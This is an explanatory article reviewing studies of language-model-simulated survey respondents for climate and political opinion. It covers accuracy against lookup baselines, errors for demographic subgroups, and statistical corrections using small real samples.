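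Real surveys also miss people. The seven-country survey was online, so it could not reach people without internet access, including many of the poorest people in these countries. Kennedy acknowledges that polls that select people at random can be badly wrong if analysts weight them poorly. Public comments are even less representative. The Fish and Wildlife Service received hundreds of thousands of comments, and possibly more than a million, on proposals to remove some wolves from the endangered species list, and many were form letters from organised campaigns. Critics of simulation should compare it with these methods as they work in practice.

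The most promising use of simulated opinion may be deciding where to spend a small survey budget. Suppose a ministry can afford surveys in five of its 20 districts and wants to find the districts where a carbon tax has the least support. A model that ranks the districts slightly better than chance would help, and the surveys would replace its guesses in the five districts it picked.

However, nothing would correct the guesses in the other 15. If the model overstates support in poor districts, the ministry won't survey them and won't discover the mistake. Surveying a few districts chosen at random would reduce that risk. There is also little evidence yet that a model can rank places well without survey data, and the one attempt in the 125-country study failed.

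Survey specialists disagree more in tone than in substance about how worried to be about synthetic respondents. Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, accept that synthetic respondents pose a real risk to the field. They call for a measured response because survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. Their *Nature* essay presents no new data, so it can't settle whether simulated opinion is good enough for any particular policy.

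Pew Research Center is stricter and interviews only real people for its published results. Pew's reputation depends on surveys, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection is not only about the errors found in its own tests and others. Kennedy expects that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but still thinks the point of a poll is to ask them.

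## Can the errors be corrected, and how would a user know?

Some of the errors can be corrected. Asking a model for percentages instead of single answers brings its overall results much closer to real ones, and training it on survey data reduced its errors for every group in the largest test. But neither method makes the figure for a particular minority reliable. Correcting that figure requires answers from real members of the group, and a researcher who has those answers often learns little more from the simulation.

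### Adding attitudes to the profile

GPT-4's predictions were more accurate when it was told what a person already thought about climate change, but this information exists only for people who have taken a climate survey. Choi and colleagues also found that models rely on such attitudes far more than real people's answers justify.

The test becomes more circular as the attitude added to the prompt gets closer to the question being asked. In *Designing Domain-Specific Large Language Models*, Lin (2024) gave models profiles of British people. One example profile includes the person's answer about how environmentally friendly their lifestyle is, which is also one of the ten questions Lin used to score the models. If that answer stayed in the prompt when the model was asked the lifestyle question, the model only had to repeat it.

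Predicting people's answers to a new question from their earlier answers isn't circular, but it may improve accuracy only slightly. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise each person's earlier answers and added the summary to the demographic profile. Across two Pew opinion questions and one on diet, the average error of the simulated mean fell from 56% to 51% of the true value, although the error rose on one of the Pew questions.

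### Leaving traits out and asking for fairness

Researchers can also change what the prompt says about identity. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) simulated 10,912 American voters from three presidential elections, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly and came within about 3 points of the overall result, but their errors for some groups were much larger.

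The researchers then removed one trait at a time from the 2020 profiles. The table shows the largest error, in percentage points, among the groups that each trait defines.

| Trait left out | Claude, before | Claude, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Education | 10.9 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Race | 12.4 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 |

Leaving out gender helped both models and didn't significantly reduce their accuracy on individuals. In Claude's simulation, the gap between women's and men's votes was 3.6 times the real gap with gender in the profile and 1.3 times without it. Leaving out race hurt both models. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the real share to 18.5 points too low. Llama's largest error for any racial group fell slightly, but its average error across racial groups rose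 by 41%.

The result for gender shouldn't be applied to climate questions. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the models understated the difference between women's and men's climate opinions. Removing gender from those profiles would give the models even less information for predicting a difference, so the error would probably grow. Whether a trait belongs in the profile depends on whether the model overuses it on the question at hand, and checking that requires real people's answers.

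Instructions to be fair did worse. Qi and colleagues told the models to take care not to understate how people of the voter's own race or ethnicity prefer to vote. Claude's largest error for any racial or ethnic group rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points for 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 for 2020. The 25.8-point error was for Native Americans, whom Claude had already predicted to vote too Democratic, and the instruction increased that bias. The sample included only 89 Native Americans, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. The instruction probably strengthened whatever the model already associated with the group's label.

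Asking five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people. Putting the fairness instruction in its own part of the prompt cut Llama's largest gender error for 2012 from 12.7 to 5.4 points. But the simulation had been too Republican throughout, and this change moved every group towards the Democrats, so it corrected the overall Republican lean more than the differences between groups.

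### Profiles with political predispositions

Ordinary profiles also produce simulated people whose opinions are too strongly correlated. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. Raising the temperature, or telling the model that people hold mixed views, weakens these correlations mainly by making the answers more random. With one model, simulated people then switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions when asked again, compared with 8% for real people asked again after ten days.

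The remedy gives each simulated person fixed individual traits. A random draw sets how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about six values such as tradition and security, and where they differ from their own party. One example profile describes a strong Democrat whose climate views are "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics". Simulated people who rarely follow politics differ from their party in more places, in line with research on real voters. The researchers then sharpen the model's probabilities so that each person answers consistently, and adjust the results to match real survey totals for the public or for each party.

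They tested this method on a survey of 622 Americans that included climate questions. With Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, correlations between unrelated subjects fell to 1.1 times their strength among real people, compared with about 1.7 times for ordinary profiles made to answer as consistently as people do. Simulated people switched sides on 7% of questions. The method is less convincing with GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger commercial model. Once the results were adjusted to match party totals, it reproduced the correlations less well than simply telling the model that people hold mixed views.

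This remedy improves the internal structure of a simulated public but not its level of concern. The method takes survey totals as an input, so it can't estimate how many conservatives support a climate policy. It also can't identify which conservatives support the policy, because it chooses at random who departs from the typical conservative position, and so it won't reproduce any systematic difference between Black and White conservatives.

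### Asking for a whole distribution

The easiest remedy is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Gong and colleagues found that this captures disagreement within groups much better than role-played answers. Chen and colleagues confirmed the advantage for overall results in their July 2026 benchmark, which used American attitudes from the General Social Survey and values in 63 countries from the World Values Survey. Their approximate results are below, converted to the Jensen-Shannon distance used earlier, where 0 is a perfect match.

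| Questions | One answer at a time | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| American attitudes | 0.24–0.30 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Values in 63 countries | 0.48–0.62 | 0.19–0.21 |

The bottom right figure leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to return usable percentages for 85% of those requests.

Using percentages did not reliably correct the exaggerated differences between groups. With percentages, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median excess in eta-squared (the share of variation that lies between groups) rose from 8 to 10 percentage points on the American questions and barely changed on the international ones. Llama 3.3 70B's median excess fell from 14 to 5 points on the international questions.

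Percentages also don't show how answers to different questions are related. A model can estimate that 60% of a group worry about warming and 40% oppose a carbon tax, but those figures don't show how many people do both. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a Lithuanian workplace survey to test fourteen models that return only probabilities. The average probabilities matched the real spread of answers to each question well, but most models that write text reproduced the correlations between questions better.

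### Training a model on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model itself. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,229 Pew questions and the percentage of people in each of 22 groups of Americans who chose each answer. They adjusted the models until the probabilities of the answer letters came closer to those percentages, then tested the models on questions from other surveys.

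Each model's score is how far its answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, so lower is better. On the new Pew questions, Llama 3 70B improved from 0.138 to 0.094. Spreading answers evenly over the options would score 0.178, and a resample of the real respondents would score about 0.031. Across four models, the published scores imply reductions of 32% to 40%, less than the 46% in the paper's abstract.

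The next table gives the scores by group for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Of these groups, only moderates were in the training data.

| Group | Before | After | Resampled real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Very liberal | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| Race recorded as "other" | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.050 |
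| Orthodox Christian | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.083 |

The simulations improved most for very conservative people, which is encouraging for climate, where this group had the largest error of any broad group. They improved least for people whose race was recorded as "other". Suh and colleagues suspect that this category is too mixed to infer its opinions from those of other racial groups. Part of the remaining error for both groups is survey noise, since even resampled real people match their own group's results less well when the group is small.

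Besides shifting the answers towards real opinion in general, fine-tuning made them better reflect the education level named in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, naming a level did little to bring the answers closer to those of people at that level. Afterwards it did, even for levels missing from the training data. Suh and colleagues leave intersectional groups and changes of opinion over time as open questions.

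A method that improves accuracy on average across hundreds of questions may not improve it on a new one. Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same Pew data and tested them on two newer Pew questions. The simulated means were off by 45% and 33% of the true value, compared with 48% and 31% for models that received only demographic profiles. It is also unclear how well fine-tuning works for new countries. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes an earlier method for fine-tuning on international surveys as generalising to new questions and countries, while Chen and colleagues describe the same method as still struggling to generalise.

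Of these studies, only Lin's deals with environmental opinion. Lin fine-tuned three OpenAI models on the UK Household Longitudinal Study, which follows about 40,000 households. Some of the results for GPT-4o are below.

| Answer | Before | After | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay more for environmentally friendly products | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| Own lifestyle contributes to climate change | 43% | 15% | 13% |
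| Buys a green electricity tariff | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| Belongs to an environmental group | 40% | 30% | 50% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the exaggerated enthusiasm. But Lin doesn't report a test on questions left out of the training, so the models may have learned the totals for ten questions without learning anything that would help them answer a new one. On the expected impact of climate change, all five of GPT-4o's percentages were within 0.02 points of the real ones, which would rarely happen between two samples of real people.

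The data have problems too. The real figures for environmental groups add up to only 80%, so the one result in the table that got worse may reflect a faulty benchmark. Highest qualification was missing for 97% of people, and Lin filled in the values, so the models can't have learned much about education. Lin also reports that fine-tuning raised simulated support for carbon taxes among high earners from 65% to 82%, and opposition among low earners from 35% to 55%. Without survey figures for the two groups, readers can't tell whether the wider gap is a correction or a stereotype.

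### Simulated people against a lookup table

A simulation can look accurate without predicting answers any better than a simple lookup of how people with the same demographics usually respond. Chen and colleagues therefore compared their simulation with such a lookup. They split the real respondents in half and built the lookup from one half. Where it had no entry for an exact combination of traits, it used the answers of a broader group and, as a last resort, of everyone. They then tested the lookup and four models on the other half.

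The full data covered 14,704 Americans who answered 10 questions and 91,774 people in 63 countries who answered 16. None of the questions were about climate. The models simulated about 100 people per question, twice each. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's exact answer.

| Method | US, one answer | US, percentages | 63 countries, one answer | 63 countries, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
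| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| *Lookup* | *58.9%* | *58.9%* | *38.8%* | *38.8%* |

No model beat the lookup. The best models tied with it on the American questions, but a regression on the same demographics did better than all of them, at 62.2%. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 points behind the lookup. If a model often returned unusable percentages, its score counts only the people for whom it gave usable ones, and the lookup's score for those people differs slightly from the one in the table.

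Exact matching is a harsh test because it counts a near miss on a ten-point scale as a complete failure. Chen and colleagues also measured the probability each method gave to the answer a person actually chose. On this measure, the models still did worse than the lookup in the international comparison, but the gap was much smaller. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was typically 3% to 9% lower than the lookup's in relative terms.

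The lookup also has an advantage that a user may not have, because it comes from thousands of real answers to the question it predicts. A user who had those answers wouldn't need a simulation. No such lookup exists for a question that nobody has asked. A fair comparison in that case would be with the real answers to the most similar question already asked, which the benchmark didn't test.

Chen and colleagues then worked out what would happen if an organisation used the simulated answers to decide which group to target. With single answers from Sonnet, the organisation would pick the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, the model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less. Real education groups differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible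 for providing for people, while simulated ones differed by 74.

With only about 100 simulated people per question, chance also inflates these rates, though it would hardly explain a 74-point gap between a few education groups. Repeating the exercise with 100 real people per question would show how much of the problem comes from the model.

### Correcting a figure with a small human sample

The most direct remedy is to survey a few real people and measure how wrong the model is about them:

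corrected figure = simulated mean + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed.

Suppose 70% of a model's simulated members of a minority group support a carbon tax. A researcher surveys 50 real members and finds that 48% support it, compared with 72% of the simulated counterparts of those same 50 people. The simulation overstates support by 24 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the group is 70 − 24 = 46%.

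Now suppose the researcher has only a survey of the whole population, and the model's national estimate was 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points would correct the national total but leave the group's estimate at 66%, which is 20 points above the figure based on its own members. Correcting a group's estimate requires survey responses from real members of that group.

Correcting a simulated estimate for a group precisely takes survey answers from many of its members. Suppose support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, and the differences between members' real and simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 50 members, the correction's standard error is 0.6/√50, or about 8 points. If the corrected estimate of support is 46%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 62%. Cutting the standard error to 3 points would take 400 members.

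The researcher could also ignore the model and report that 48% of the 50 members support the tax. The standard error of that figure is about 7 points, so it is more precise than the corrected estimate. Simulated answers add noise unless they closely follow people's real answers. In this example, the correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.45 for the correction to improve precision, but a standard deviation of 0.6 implies a correlation of only about 0.2. That value is realistic, since *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which models given at least 500 earlier answers per person reached a correlation of 0.20.

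Krsteski and colleagues use a version that avoids this by giving the model a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected figure = λ × simulated mean + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer).

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. With a very large simulated sample, the best weight in the example is about 0.23. The estimate becomes 47.5%, and the standard error falls from 7.1 points to 6.9, about the same improvement as adding two respondents.

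Their own results are similar. They used answers from 100 real respondents to correct four simulation methods, again for two Pew questions and one on diet. Errors are percentages of the true mean, averaged over the three questions. The last column shows the gain in precision over using the 100 people alone, expressed as extra respondents.

| Simulation | Uncorrected error | Error, full weight | Error, best weight | Extra respondents, best weight |
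|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profiles | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Profiles with earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on Pew data | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey's earlier waves | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

The fall from 86% to 3.5% came mostly from the real respondents' answers. The best weights for the simulated answers averaged 0.15 for diet and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two Pew questions. At 0.05, the corrected figure is almost entirely the average of the 100 real answers. When the simulated answers had full weight, every method was less precise than using the 100 real answers alone.

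Krsteski and colleagues also used the diet data to test how a correction based on the whole population affects individual groups. The error fell for six of seven groups, for example from 5.8% to 3.5% for Black Americans, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The same problem could occur with climate opinion. The models that Kim and colleagues tested overstated Americans' average support for climate action but understated support among very conservative people, so subtracting the average overstatement would roughly double the error for that group.

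The correction also can't make up for people who refuse to take part. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's opinions affected whether they responded. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time. If people who don't care about the climate hang up on a telephone survey, the correction moves the model's estimates towards the opinions of those who stayed on the line.

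### Checks to demand before using a simulated figure

A user should first compare the simulation with a simple baseline on the same people and questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 47 language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with the same distributions and correlations as real ones. On an index of resemblance to real respondents, the best model scored 0.813 and a copula fitted to other people's answers scored 0.824. A second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models, so a high score on a small sample doesn't show that a simulation is as good as a survey. The user should also test the exact model version in use, because the newest release scored clearly below an earlier one in 5 of 10 product lines and clearly above in none.

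The questions should be new to the model. The safest way to ensure this is to record its predictions before anyone answers, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did for 22 questions on subjects such as housing and transport. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model predicted an average of 0.58 for how long people had kept their windows open, and the survey average was 0.61. For how often people walked, it predicted 0.30, but the survey average was 0.67. An agency planning to ask about a heat-pump subsidy could record a model's predictions and then compare them with the results of a small pilot survey.

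The windows prediction had a variance of 0.03, compared with a real variance of 0.13, a ratio of about 0.23. Averages alone would have made the prediction look excellent. Users should be shown this ratio for each question, both overall and within groups, because exaggerated differences between groups can hide missing disagreement inside them.

Reports of a model's errors should state their direction for every group the decision affects, including intersectional groups, and the number of real respondents in each group. With 50 respondents, the margin of error is about 14 points. When Qi and colleagues split racial groups by gender, Claude's largest error rose to between 14 and 18 points, depending on the election. They then randomly shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times to see how large an error small samples alone would produce. The error from the real split was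 larger than chance would explain for 2012 and 2016, but not for 2020. Anyone claiming that a model fails a particular intersectional group should run this test first.

Finally, the supplier of a simulated figure should repeat the simulation with the answer options and profile facts in different orders, and report the full range of results. Repeating an identical prompt isn't enough. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, an identical repeat changed 1% to 3% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, while reversing the answer options changed about 10%. On the international questions, reversing the options changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's. The supplier should also count unusable answers. Counting Llama 3.1 8B's unusable percentages as wrong lowers its accuracy on the international questions from 18% to 3%.
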